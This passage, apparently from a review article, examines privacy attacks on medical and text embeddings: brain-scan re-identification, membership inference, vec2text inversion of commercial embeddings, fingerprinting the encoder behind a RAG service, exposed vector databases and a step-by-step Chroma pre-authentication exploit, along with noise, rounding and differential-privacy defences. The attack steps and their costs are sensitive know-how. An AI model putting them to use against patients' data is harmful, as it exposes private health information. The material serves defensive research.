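None of these encoders was trained to recognise people. DINO-ViT was trained only on ordinary photographs, yet it matched 82% of the scans in OASIS-2. This works because brain anatomy is itself distinctive. Bajar and colleagues also tried 15 measurements of brain anatomy without any neural network vector, and these matched 75% of scans in OASIS-2 and 99.9% in MIRIAD. Every encoder did better on MIRIAD, probably partly because a brain changes little in two weeks. Each person in MIRIAD also has more scans to match against.

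The test made the attack easier than it would be in practice in two ways. The collections are small, and a database of a million patients would contain many more brains that happen to resemble Maria's. Every stolen scan also had at least one true match among the others, whereas a real attacker wouldn't know whether the person they want is in the database and would have to decide when a match is close enough to believe.

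For that decision, the researchers offer a second measure, which a hospital with repeat scans of its own patients can compute before a release. It compares the similarity scores of scan pairs from the same person with those of pairs from different people. It is 0 if no score makes it more likely than not that a pair comes from the same person, and 1 if the two sets of scores never overlap. On OASIS-2, it was 0.93 for AnatCL and 0.26 for SAM-Med3D.

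Matching is less reliable for other organs, and its cause is in dispute. In *Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models*, Nebbia and colleagues (2025) report that foundation model features re-identified 40.3% of colour photographs of the retina, 46.3% of retinal cross-sections and 25.9% of chest X-rays. After they trained a network specifically to recognise patients, the rates rose to 82.3%, 93.9% and 63.7%. According to Bajar and colleagues, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) replied in the same journal that near-identical images, rather than foundation models, explain the matches. Any reasonable comparison will pair two pictures of an eye taken a second apart, which shows little about whether pictures from different years would match. This is less of a problem for the brain scans, because Bajar and colleagues dropped 185 repeat scans from the same session.

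### Why the two risks rank encoders differently

AnatCL was the most vulnerable of the five encoders to linkage but revealed sex the least reliably. SAM-Med3D was the least vulnerable to linkage but revealed sex more reliably than any other encoder except Brain-MRI-SSL. A hospital that picked the safest encoder on one test would therefore have picked one that did poorly on the other.

The two attacks need different information. Sex is a single bit, so knowing it only narrows the candidates to about half of the patients. Singling out one person among 150 takes log₂ 150 ≈ 7.2 bits, and those bits have to stay the same from one visit to the next. An encoder could return two numbers, the first always 1 for women and −1 for men, and the second varying more between one patient's visits than between patients. A probe would then predict sex perfectly, but the vector nearest to a woman's scan would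 often belong to another woman. If an encoder instead gave each patient a stable random number, matching would always work, but no probe could learn to predict a new patient's sex.

The similarity score also sums over every number in the vector, so a sex signal that sits in a few of them hardly affects it, whereas a classifier can use only those few.

Bajar and colleagues point to training and data preparation to explain the encoders' results. AnatCL's developers trained it to place people with similar brain anatomy close together, using three anatomical measures that alone match scans nearly as well as the full vectors. It also works on maps of grey matter after software has warped each brain to a common shape. The warping may remove differences in overall head size, which would make sex harder to infer, though nobody has tested this. SAM-Med3D learned to outline organs and receives scans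 without any preparation specific to the brain. Because the five encoders differ in design, training data and preparation, the experiment can't isolate a cause.

*Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (2026) describes a model that learned to recognise individual eyes. Its embeddings clearly distinguished patients, but logistic regression on them had limited success at predicting demographic and disease variables in the Rotterdam Study, a long-running Dutch study of ageing. Leaking such embeddings would be dangerous, even though a demographic probe would make them look fairly safe.

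### Rebuilding faces

Developers train face recognition encoders to link photos of the same person by giving them similar vectors, and to give photos of different people dissimilar ones. A phone or border gate stores a person's vector, called a template. Anyone who steals a template and can run the same encoder can match it to photos of that person.

An attacker who has no photo to compare can try to reconstruct the face from its embedding. The method resembles GEIA's for text, except that the attacker trains an image generator on public photos and their embeddings. Computer-vision researchers have reconstructed recognisable faces this way since the 2010s. A reconstruction may have the wrong hair or background and still pass a recognition system, because no two photos of a person produce the same embedding and the system has to accept anything close enough to the stored template. With black-box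 access to the model, the attacker can embed each attempt and compare it with the target, as vec2text does with its drafts.

Medical images can contain faces too, because a brain scan records the surface of the head. According to Bajar and colleagues, Boutet and colleagues showed in 2023 that software could rebuild a three-dimensional face from a brain scan and match it to public photographs. In response, hospitals often delete the face from the scan, which is called defacing. In an earlier study, Bajar, Maouche and Frindel tried four defacing methods and still re-identified 66% to 73% of the people by comparing their brains. All of these attacks started from the scans themselves, and the experiments with the five encoders didn't try to rebuild faces from vectors.

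Attackers can also use embeddings to reconstruct images that were never meant to be released. *Reconstructing Training Images from Foundation Model Parameters in the Healthcare Domain* describes attacks that recover the embeddings of training images from the weights of a fine-tuned model, then turn those embeddings into pictures. A company that publishes its model is exposed to this attack even if it keeps all its embeddings private.

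### Whose records trained the classifier

Hospitals usually take a frozen encoder and train only a small classifier, called a head, on its embeddings of their patients' data. Membership inference on the head can then reveal whose data was used to train it.

Askari and Golnari measured how much such heads reveal. They trained 200 heads to detect diseases, each on a random half of 10,500 patients, so that every patient was in the training data of exactly 100 heads. For each X-ray they recorded how strongly each head favoured the correct labels. A head tends to be surer of examples it has already seen, so the 100 heads that had trained on the X-ray usually scored higher than the 100 that hadn't. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores within each set of heads, the vulnerability of the record is

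θ = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)),

where Φ turns its argument into a probability using the bell curve. Suppose the heads that trained on Maria's X-ray score 2 on average, the others score 1, and both sets have a standard deviation of 0.5. Then θ = Φ(1/0.71) ≈ 0.92. This is the AUROC with which an attacker could tell the two kinds of head apart by their score on her X-ray. To attack a single head, one asks which of the two bell curves its score fits better.

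The results below come from one run on RAD-DINO vectors of CheXpert images. The larger heads have one hidden layer, and an epoch is roughly one pass through the training data.

| Head | AUROC for disease | AUROC for membership | Members caught at 1 false alarm per 1,000 non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.779 | 0.694 | 3.0% |
| 8 hidden units, 30 epochs | 0.665 | 0.552 | 0.4% |
| 512 hidden units, 5 epochs | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.5% |
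| 512 hidden units, 30 epochs | 0.770 | 0.907 | 12.6% |

Every row uses the same vectors. After five epochs, a large head leaked no more than a linear one. After thirty, it had started to memorise patients and leaked much more than the linear head, without getting any better at finding disease. With the other two encoders, the fully trained large head also leaked more than the linear one.

The last column is a better measure of the harm than the AUROC. If 1 in 100 people on an attacker's list were in the training data, then at this false-alarm rate about 56% of the people the attacker flagged would be true members with the large head after thirty epochs, and about 23% with the linear head.

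These numbers are close to the worst case. The attacker needs the patient's X-ray or its vector, its correct labels, and data from enough similar patients to train comparison heads. The attacker also needs the head's numerical outputs, and a service that returns only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" gives them less information.

Askari and Golnari mainly tested whether the patients whose demographics are easiest to infer from the vectors are also the easiest to identify as training members. They scored each patient on both and correlated the ranks, controlling for the number of X-rays, the number of findings and similar factors. Because a small study could miss a real correlation, they used a stricter test, which required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. All 72 combinations of attribute, encoder, head and run on CheXpert passed, and the largest correlation was 0.035.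 On a second collection, from the US National Institutes of Health, 22 of 28 passed. The six failures all involved age and fully trained large heads. Their correlations were negative, so patients whose age was easier to infer were slightly harder to identify as training members.

An erasure experiment supports the same conclusion. Removing the linearly readable part of sex, race and age from the vectors barely changed the membership AUROC for the linear head on RAD-DINO, which went from 0.694 to 0.695. The erasure was incomplete, since a nonlinear probe could still predict sex almost perfectly.

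The comparison between whole encoders is less clear. RAD-DINO encoded demographics most clearly and its heads leaked the most, followed by DINOv2 and then BiomedCLIP on both measures. With three encoders, the matching order could be chance, or richer vectors may give a head more to memorise and a probe more to detect.

Leakage was greatest for patients with many findings, rare findings or few similar patients nearby in the vector space, although these features left most of the variation unexplained. Nature Asia's *Privacy risks from medical AI models* (2026) summarises a larger study of medical AI, published in Nature by Knolle and colleagues, as finding that under-represented groups may face disproportionately higher risks. Askari and Golnari note that the size of the groups partly explains that pattern. A patient from a small group has fewer similar patients around her, so the two studies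 may reflect the same mechanism.

Askari and Golnari tested only small heads on frozen chest X-ray encoders. Fine-tuning the entire encoder on a hospital's own patients gives the model far more capacity to memorise them, and it is untested whether demographics would still be irrelevant to membership in the training data then.

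## What is known about commercial services and exposed databases

Many companies use a commercial encoder from OpenAI, Mistral or another provider and store the vectors in a database that they or a hosting company run. Researchers have tested how well an attacker can recover information from the vectors of two such encoders. Security companies have searched the internet for these databases and found some open to anyone.

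### Vec2text against OpenAI and Mistral

Elaasar and Lopes trained vec2text to reconstruct texts from embeddings produced by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. Vec2text drafts a text, embeds the draft, and uses that embedding to correct it. For comparison, Elaasar and Lopes also included GTR-base, the open encoder used in the original vec2text experiments. They trained on about 8.8 million web passages, then tried to reconstruct 4,000 English texts of 60 to 80 characters from their embeddings.

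The texts fall into five categories of 800 each. The first is general instructions from a public collection of user prompts. The second is instructions from the same collection that contain a health-related word such as "patient" or "symptom". A language model reworded the general instructions to make the third. The last two are Wikipedia passages and short pieces of Python, JavaScript and SQL.

| Text | text-embedding-3-small, exact match | mistral-embed, exact match | GTR-base, exact match |
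|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Reworded general instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related instructions may have done worst because many of them follow a template such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a decoder learns to predict. Patients don't write to their clinics in templates, so 47% may be too high for messages like Maria's. Elaasar and Lopes tested no clinical notes or patient records, and they warn against applying the figure to either.

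Some reconstructions got the wording wrong but kept the sensitive information. In one example, a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults was reconstructed as a question about its symptoms and treatment. Elaasar and Lopes didn't count how often reconstructions preserved names, numbers or diagnoses, so a clinic can't use the test to estimate how many of its patients' illnesses an attacker would learn.

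Code was the hardest to recover. The reconstruction of a one-line function that adds two numbers had different variable names and a broken last step. This is mildly reassuring for a code editor like Cursor, which stores embeddings of its customers' files, but the test covered only snippets of a line or two.

OpenAI's encoder has the longest vectors of the three and leaked the most in every category, but length may not be the reason. The encoders also differ in training and design, and GTR-base, with 768 numbers per vector, had a higher BLEU score on the reworded instructions than Mistral, with 1,024 (24 against 14). Customers can ask OpenAI for shorter vectors, but Elaasar and Lopes didn't test whether those leak less.

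All of these figures come from one training run per encoder. With 800 texts, sampling error alone is about 3.5 points either way for a result near 47%, and nobody has measured how much results would vary between training runs. The gaps between encoders are far larger than the sampling error on health-related instructions, but not on code.

### The cost of the attack

Training on five graphics processors with 48 GB of memory each took about 62 hours against OpenAI's encoder and about 61 against Mistral's, or a little over 300 processor-hours per encoder. The inverter took 13 to 15 hours of each run, and the corrector took the rest. Elaasar and Lopes report no total for API fees. At the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues used, embedding 8.8 million passages of 70 tokens would cost about $62, and embedding the drafts that the corrector learns from would roughly double that.

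They adapted the published vec2text code with five changes, mostly to handle different vector lengths and to call Mistral's API. They released their code but not the trained models. After training, the attack took about 55 minutes for 800 OpenAI vectors on one processor, or roughly four seconds each. At that speed, someone who had copied 10,000 vectors from a clinic would need about half a day to process them.

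### Why the older figure was 92%

Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages from GTR-base vectors, but Elaasar and Lopes recovered 9% of their Wikipedia passages from the same encoder's vectors. Improvements in encoders can't explain the drop, so it must come from differences in the attacks and the texts.

Part of the difference comes from the search. Elaasar and Lopes corrected a single draft for up to five rounds. Morris and colleagues reached 92% by correcting several drafts at a time for fifty rounds, and 52% by correcting one draft for fifty rounds.

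The training texts probably matter as much. Morris and colleagues tested their model on the kind of passage it had trained on, while Elaasar and Lopes trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens and tested on single sentences from other sources. The Amsterdam researchers who reran vec2text had already found that a model trained on longer texts recovers far fewer short texts than one trained on texts of that short length. Elaasar and Lopes also ignored capitalization when counting matches, which should have raised their recovery rate rather than lowered it.

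Nobody has separated these causes. But an attacker with the same five processors could train on short health messages and search for longer, and I see no reason why this would do worse than the attack in the table. I therefore read the figures as the results of a fairly plain attack, not as an upper limit.

### Finding out which encoder a service uses

Vec2text works only against a known encoder, and many services don't reveal theirs. An attacker can identify the encoder with the method of Raelijohn and colleagues, which uses the documents that a search service returns.

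The attacker sends a question and compares the set of documents the service returns, S_v, with the set S_c that a candidate would return:

J = |S_v ∩ S_c| / |S_v ∪ S_c|.

Suppose a health website answers a query with leaflets on insomnia, antidepressants and exercise. A candidate that picks the same three leaflets scores 1 and stays on the list. A candidate that picks insomnia, antidepressants and diet scores 0.5, because the two sets share two of four distinct leaflets, and is dropped. The attacker keeps sending queries until one candidate remains.

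With three documents per answer, about one in six machine-written questions ruled out every wrong candidate encoder at once. With five, 61% did, because longer lists have more chances to differ. Questions that rule out only some candidates can be combined, so an attacker usually needs only a few questions. Odd inputs worked best. Besides the random strings, all 11 bare commands, such as "Short answer only", and all 11 questions about the system itself identified the encoder.

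They repeated the test with three encoders in AnythingLLM, an open-source application for building RAG systems. The language models generally refused to respond to random letters, but the software had already retrieved passages, which the attacker could see.

Many search systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the first results. Raelijohn and colleagues found that more of the machine-written questions worked when only the target had one (1,860 against 1,249). This increase overstates the risk, because they counted a question as a success when every wrong candidate's list differed from the target's. A reranker on the target alone would often make the right encoder's list differ too, so the attacker could rule out the true encoder along with the others.

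The method can save a lot of work for someone holding stolen vectors. Six of the 13 encoders return vectors of 768 numbers, so a vector of that length could have come from any of the six, and each would need its own inverter and corrector. A few questions to the company's public search page could identify the right encoder, provided that the page uses the same one as the stolen database. Raelijohn and colleagues worry most about the vectors of users' questions. One of their test collections comes from a homework service in Québec, where a pupil might mention a relative's illness.

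The experiments did not cover closed encoders such as OpenAI's or different ways of cutting documents into passages. An attacker who guessed wrongly how the service cuts its documents might find that no candidate matches.

### Hiding the encoder

Raelijohn and colleagues measured only one defence in full, a minimum similarity below which the service returns nothing. The table shows how many questions still singled out the encoder when each answer contained three documents, and how the threshold affected search quality, measured as the share of relevant passages among the first thousand results.

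| Minimum similarity | Identifying questions, of 7,433 | Relevant passages found, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Relevant passages found, e5-large-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,249 | 97% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 1,247 | 97% | 98% |
| 0.50 | 580 | 93% | 98% |
| 0.60 | 194 | 82% | 98% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 39% | 98% |

At similarity thresholds of 0.50 and above, all the random strings, commands and questions about the system stopped working. How many relevant passages the filter also removes depends on the encoder. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a threshold strict enough to stop nearly all the questions also removed most of the relevant passages. With e5-large-v2, the filter removed no relevant passages, but only because that encoder gives almost every document a high similarity. On average, 999 of 1,000 documents passed even the strictest threshold, so the filter hardly changed what an attacker would see.

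A service could also hide the passages it retrieved, but its users could then no longer check where an answer came from. Alternatively, it could mix in random documents, which might make the answers worse. Raelijohn and colleagues discuss both measures but did not test them.

### What providers keep

OpenAI's default 30-day limit on keeping abuse-monitoring logs applies only to its own copy of a request. The vector stays in the clinic's database until somebody deletes it, perhaps for years. Elaasar and Lopes recommend that companies give stored embeddings the same access controls and retention periods as the source text.

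Outsiders could get embeddings from Google's chest X-ray encoder, which Glocker and colleagues examined, without seeing its weights. The brain-scan encoders that Bajar and colleagues tested are public, so a hospital can run them without sending scans to any company. An attacker can also download them and run queries that no provider can monitor.

### Databases open to the internet

In April 2025 the security company UpGuard (2025) searched the public internet for installations of Chroma, an open-source vector database. It found 1,170, and 406 of them returned data without requiring a login. Chroma requires no login by default, according to its documentation.

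Most of the 406 exposed databases held little of interest. Many were experiments, and several described the amenities of rental flats and hotels in and around India. One contained customer-support chats that the owner had apparently loaded to improve a chatbot, and another leaked personal information about people who make content for the design company Canva.

Orca Security, which sells cloud-security software, found names, national ID numbers, diagnoses, health-insurance details and photographs of patients in open databases running Weaviate, Milvus and Chroma, as well as facial recognition records tied to employee profiles. One database indexed support tickets in which customers had typed their passwords, and Orca's researchers used these to log in to the customers' accounts elsewhere. The company gives no count, so its findings don't show how common such exposures are. *What We Found Scanning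 the Internet in 2026* (2026), from the scanning service LeakIX, also gives no total, but its examples include uranium-mining documents that anyone could search.

In the cases Orca Security describes, the databases store the text next to the vectors, so an intruder does not need to invert the embeddings. But the matching texts and vectors can help an intruder invert other embeddings from the same encoder. ALGEN, the attack that fits a linear map, needs only about a thousand pairs. A company that stores vectors without text could therefore lose some of its protection if a partner using the same private encoder left a database open.

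### Flaws in the software

Requiring a login doesn't protect a database if a flaw in the software lets people bypass it. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer disclosed such a flaw in Chroma's Python server, described in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026).

1. An outsider sends a request to create a new collection and names an embedding model, which they have published themselves on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.
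2. The request includes a setting that allows the model to bring its own program code.
3. The server downloads the model and runs the code.
4. Only then does the server check the login and reject the request.

By that point the attacker controls the server process and can read the stored data, along with any passwords and API keys the process can access. If one of those keys is for the embedding API, the attacker also learns which provider the company uses and can query it at the company's expense.

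Tonglet found that 73% of the Chroma servers visible on the internet ran version 1.0.0 or later, where the flaw exists. Fewer are vulnerable, because Chroma's ready-made packages have used a different server, written in Rust, since that version. HiddenLayer gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45829 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The database's staff had not yet scored it themselves. Chroma had no fix at the time of the disclosure, and HiddenLayer had tried to reach the company four times since February.

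The Milvus database opened a second network port by default, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. It accepted every command on that port without a login, including commands to change data and manage passwords. The developers fixed this in versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10. Until version 1.10.0, AnythingLLM, the application in which Raelijohn and colleagues tested their method, exposed the API key for its Qdrant vector database to users who had not logged in, according to PointGuard AI's *AnythingLLM Exposes Vector Database API Key to Unauthenticated Users*. PointGuard AI, a security vendor, knew of no confirmed exploitation.

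### The breach at Qdrant

In late November 2026, an intruder got into the cloud of Qdrant, a German company that hosts vector databases, according to a customer notice reported by the Russian site SecurityLab (Antipov, 2026, *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку*). The intruder used stolen credentials for Qdrant's internal automation to gain administrative rights in part of the cloud, then obtained further credentials for the systems that run customers' databases. Qdrant's security team noticed the intrusion on December 3.

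Qdrant has neither established nor ruled out that anyone copied data from customers' databases. The intruder could also read the directory of Qdrant Cloud users, which includes names and email addresses. Qdrant kept no log of reads of the directory, so it can't tell whether the intruder read it. It has replaced the credentials and told customers to change their keys and check their own logs. On December 6, Qdrant's *Security maintenance* (2026) announced urgent work in one Azure region, with each customer's database offline for about half an hour while the company replaced the machines it ran on.

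What the intruder could learn depends on whether each customer had uploaded passages or only vectors.

### Has anyone inverted stolen vectors?

No public report seems to describe an attacker turning stolen vectors back into text, although a thorough search of incident catalogues might find one. Such a case would be hard to detect. The attacker decodes the vectors on their own computer, where the victim can't see it. The embedding provider might see a burst of requests, but it can't know that someone is comparing the returned embeddings with a stolen vector. A company that has lost only vectors may also believe it has lost nothing readable, and so never check whether its text is circulating.

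The absence of public reports is some evidence that criminals do not routinely publish or sell text reconstructed from vectors, since a victim would probably have recognised their own words and asked how they got out. But an intruder who finds passages and passwords stored in plain text has little reason to spend 62 hours training a decoder. Inversion poses the most risk to companies that removed the text from their databases, and there is no count of how many have done so.

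## Tests of added noise, rounding and differential privacy

A clinic that fears a breach like Qdrant's could alter its vectors before storing them to make a stolen copy less useful. The simplest ways are to add a little random noise to every number or to round the numbers off. Early tests suggested that this stops inversion and barely harms search, but in most of them the attacker didn't know about the changes.

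### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much the output of a randomised procedure can depend on one person's data. In its central form, a trusted organisation holds everyone's records and adds noise to what it publishes. In its local form, each owner adds the noise before the data leaves their hands, so the clinic would protect every vector before sending it to the database company. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, give the local definition. A procedure M satisfies it with strength ε if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set of outputs O,

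Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O].

With ε = 1, no output can be more than 2.7 times as likely for one text as for another. If an intruder initially thinks a vector is equally likely to come from Maria Keller's message or from an invoice reminder, studying the vector can make the intruder at most 73% sure which it was. This holds for every decoder, even if its designer knows exactly how the clinic added the noise.

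Developers can also train an encoder with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record affects the weights. This helps against membership inference, but it doesn't protect new text embedded after training, because the finished encoder still gives each message an exact vector that an attacker can try to invert. A vendor's "differentially private embedding model" could mean protection for the training records or for the text customers submit, so a buyer has to ask which.

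### The noise that the promise requires

The Gaussian mechanism adds an independent draw from a bell curve, with standard deviation σ, to each number. It meets a slightly looser definition, which adds a small δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. For ε below 1, the textbook formula for enough noise is

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

Here the sensitivity Δ is the largest possible distance between two inputs. Two vectors of length 1 that point in opposite directions are 2 apart, so Δ = 2. With ε just below 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7, because ln 125,000 is about 11.7 and the square root of twice that is about 4.84.

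The length of the noise is about σ times the square root of the number of dimensions. With σ = 9.7 and 1,536 dimensions, that is about 380 times the length of the vector. Search would fail completely, because the noise would typically shift a document's similarity to a query by 9.7, while true similarities lie between −1 and 1.

Central differential privacy needs far less noise when only statistics are published. If the clinic published only the average of 10,000 patients' vectors, replacing one patient would move the average by at most 2/10,000, and noise of about 0.001 per number would be enough. A search index can't use this method because it needs a separate vector for each text.

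Most experiments on embeddings add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number, which gives a noise vector of length about 0.4 in 1,536 dimensions. Two opposite unit vectors are then 200 standard deviations apart, so they are easy to tell apart. With δ at 0.00001, ε would be about 21,000, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. Such noise may still hinder an attack, but only experiments can show this, and only for the attacks they test.

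### A weaker promise for similar texts

Metric differential privacy asks for strong protection only between similar texts. It replaces ε with ε times the distance between the two inputs:

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O].

With noise added to the embedding, an attacker may learn that Maria wrote about her health rather than an invoice, but should struggle to tell her message from a close variant. A common method draws noise z with probability density proportional to exp(−ε‖z‖), so the average length of the noise is the number of dimensions divided by ε.

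In 1,536 dimensions, this requires hardly less noise. Suppose two versions of Maria's message name different drugs and their vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.98, which puts them 0.2 apart. For any noisy output to be at most e times as likely under one version as under the other, ε must be 5, which requires noise about 307 times as long as the vector.

Experimenters choose much larger values of ε. Kim and colleagues tested their Zero2Text attack on vectors of medical articles from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, with ε ranging from a quarter of the number of dimensions to four times that number. When ε equals the number of dimensions, the noise is about as long as the vector, and the factor for the two versions of Maria's message is e^307, which is so large that the guarantee rules out nothing, although it still holds mathematically.

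The noise hindered the attack once it was long enough. ROUGE-L was 26 without noise, 25 with noise a quarter as long as the vector, 23 with noise of equal length, 19 with twice the length and 14 with four times the length. A second mechanism, which changes only the vector's direction, gave nearly the same results. Kim and colleagues didn't measure search quality at these settings, so their results don't show whether an index with enough noise to stop the attack would still be usable.

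### Small noise against an unprepared attacker

Morris and colleagues ran the first test of noise against vec2text in 2023. They added noise to GTR-base vectors of 32-token texts and gave the attack ten rounds of correction. They measured search quality with NDCG, which scores how high the relevant documents rank among the first ten results, where 1 is perfect.

| Noise per number | Search quality (NDCG) | Attack (BLEU) |
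|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | 80 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

At a noise level of 0.01, search lost 2% of its quality and the attack lost 87% of its score. Search lost less because it compares a query q with a noisy document vector e + n, and q·(e + n) = q·e + q·n. Only the part of the noise that points along the query matters, and that part is about 0.01. Vec2text's corrector uses all 768 numbers in the difference between the stolen vector and the draft's vector. A draft with a similarity of 0.97 is about 0.25 from its target, while the noise has a length of 0.28, so the noise hides the remaining error.

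Two later studies found the same pattern. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* repeated the test on five text collections and also got the best balance with noise of 0.01. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, used ten collections. The same noise level changed NDCG by at most 0.013, though they ran only 100 queries per collection. BLEU scores for the reconstructions fell from 31–93 to 4–9. The reconstructions still shared 36% to 44% of their words with the originals, but the study has no control to show how much of this overlap comes from common words such as "the".

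Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems* that 50.7% of the texts in vec2text's original validation set also appeared in its training data. With the duplicates removed, the published model recovered 92.2% of texts exactly, compared with 94.4% before, so the overlap had inflated the original result only slightly.

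They then built encoders that differed in one design choice and trained a new vec2text model against each. The attack recovered 58% of texts exactly when the encoder averaged all the token vectors, and 50% when it used only the vector of a marker at the start of the text. Both encoders placed a passage with the answer among the first ten results for about 75% of questions. A developer could therefore reduce leakage a little without making search worse, but the attack would still recover half the texts exactly.

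Zhuang and colleagues also proposed a secret transformation of the vectors that leaves search results unchanged. Feng and colleagues describe it as multiplying every vector by a secret number and point out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling each vector to length 1.

### Attackers who expect the noise

The noise tests so far used vec2text models trained on clean vectors, and Morris and colleagues warned that training on noisy vectors might work better.

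ZSInvert needs no such training. Zhang and colleagues tested it on four encoders with noise of 0.01. F1 on GTR vectors was 54 with and without the noise, and on the other three encoders it changed by no more than four points. The attack scores each candidate by its similarity to the stolen vector, as a search engine does, so noise that doesn't harm search shouldn't harm the attack either. With noise of 0.1, F1 fell to between 30 and 38.

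These results have two weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues took their search scores for GTR from the earlier work and didn't measure search on the other three encoders. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that ZSInvert reached an F1 of only 15 on GTR and 12 on GTE with the same noise. That test used different texts, and its attacker received noisy vectors even for its own drafts, but neither difference clearly explains so large a gap.

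Wang and colleagues also built an attack specifically for noisy vectors. Their attacker can query only a service that adds fresh noise to every vector it returns. The attacker estimates the noise level to within about 1% by sending the same text ten times and measuring how much the returned vectors vary. Simply training vec2text on noisy vectors helps little, because both the stolen vector and the draft's vector contain noise. The difference between them, which the corrector uses, therefore contains noise of length 0.39 instead of 0.28.

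The remedy is to clean both vectors first. A denoising network normally learns from pairs of noisy and clean examples, and this attacker has no clean ones. But a result from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, lets them measure a denoiser's error anyway. If the denoiser changes a noisy vector y by r(y), its expected squared error is, apart from a constant, the expected value of

‖r(y)‖² + 2σ² · div r(y),

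where div r(y) adds up how fast each number's correction changes as that number changes. Nothing in this expression refers to the clean vector.

In a one-number example, the noisy values average zero and have a variance of 5, and the attacker knows that 1 of the 5 is noise. The simplest denoiser shrinks each value by a fraction a, so r(y) = −a·y and the expression becomes 5a² − 2a, which is smallest at a = 0.2. Multiplying every noisy value by 0.8 therefore lowers the average squared error from 1 to 0.8, and the attacker never sees a clean value. Wang and colleagues used a neural network as the denoiser, which can also use relationships between the numbers in a vector. It cut the squared error by 29% on GTR vectors and 24% on GTE vectors. They then trained it further together with the text decoder.

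The table shows BLEU scores on 32-token texts similar to the training data, with noise of 0.01.

| Attack | GTR-base | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2text trained and tested on clean vectors | 63 | 44 |
| Vec2text trained on clean vectors, tested on noisy ones | 13 | 8 |
| Vec2text trained and tested on noisy vectors | 19 | 12 |
| Vec2text with the denoiser, tested on noisy vectors | 49 | 32 |

The adapted attack kept 78% of the clean score on GTR, while the unadapted one kept 22%. On medical exam questions, which were not in its training data, the adapted attack scored 49, compared with 67 for the attack on clean vectors. Varying the noise wouldn't help the clinic much, since the model trained for noise of 0.01 still scored 40 at 0.02.

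Noise of 0.01 does little harm to search, but it protects far less than the 2023 figures suggested. Wang and colleagues may understate the risk. If the clinic adds its own noise to vectors from a public encoder, an attacker can run that encoder to get clean vectors for training and for every draft reconstruction, so only the stolen vector would be noisy. However, the attack needed up to seven million training texts, so a casual intruder who downloads the published vec2text model would still do badly.

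The clinic must also add noise only once per document and keep only the noisy vector. Otherwise, an intruder who found 100 noisy copies of one vector, perhaps in old backups, could average them and reduce the noise from 0.01 to 0.001. At that level, vec2text scored 72 even without being adapted to noise.

### Rounding

Many companies round vectors to save space. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts a 1,536-number vector to 12,288 bits, which is still enough to encode about 800 tokens. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* tested whether rounding also hinders vec2text.

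One of its two methods divides the range from zero to the largest number in the vector into 127 equal steps and rounds each number to the nearest step. For the vector (0.60, 0.64, 0.48), a step is 0.64/127, or about 0.005. The three numbers become 119, 127 and 95 steps, and converting them back gives (0.5997, 0.64, 0.4787).

| Text collection | NDCG before | NDCG after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
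|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.281 | 0.281 | 59 | 19 |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.207 | 0.206 | 39 | 16 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition) | 0.246 | 0.245 | 63 | 21 |
| Quora (questions) | 0.844 | 0.844 | 36 | 27 |
| SciFact (science) | 0.261 | 0.256 | 57 | 24 |

The second method, which also shifts the range to fit the vector's smallest number, gave almost identical scores. Rounding is easier to use than noise because it doesn't require choosing a noise level, and a poorly chosen level can ruin search.

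The drop is puzzlingly large, because this rounding changes a number in a vector of length 1 by at most 0.004 and usually by much less, and random noise of 0.001 lowered BLEU only from 80 to 72. The researchers suggest that rounding destroys the fine detail that reconstruction needs, but they didn't test why such small errors would do this. Von Strauss found no two texts that shared a state after 8-bit rounding, which suggests that the rounded vectors still distinguish the texts and that the published decoder couldn't handle them.

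The Amsterdam researchers warn that an attacker who knows about the rounding could retrain the decoder or add a denoiser. They also report that Zhuang and colleagues found that other rounding methods reduced recovery while preserving search, even with a new vec2text model trained for each design. Some of the protection may therefore survive retraining. Nobody seems to have tried an equivalent of the denoising attack on rounded vectors. Until someone does, a clinic should treat rounding as a way to save space that may also slow an attacker.

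### Noise aimed at chosen facts

Tsai and colleagues argue that equal noise on every number wastes much of its effect, because a clinic may want to hide names and illnesses but keep everything else. Their method, SPARSE, works as follows:

1. The owner lists the words to protect, such as names and diseases.
2. The software takes sentences that contain these words and makes copies without them.
3. It trains a classifier to tell the two sets of vectors apart, along with a weight between 0 and 1 for each number in the vector. A penalty keeps most weights near zero.
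4. It adds more noise to the numbers with high weights.

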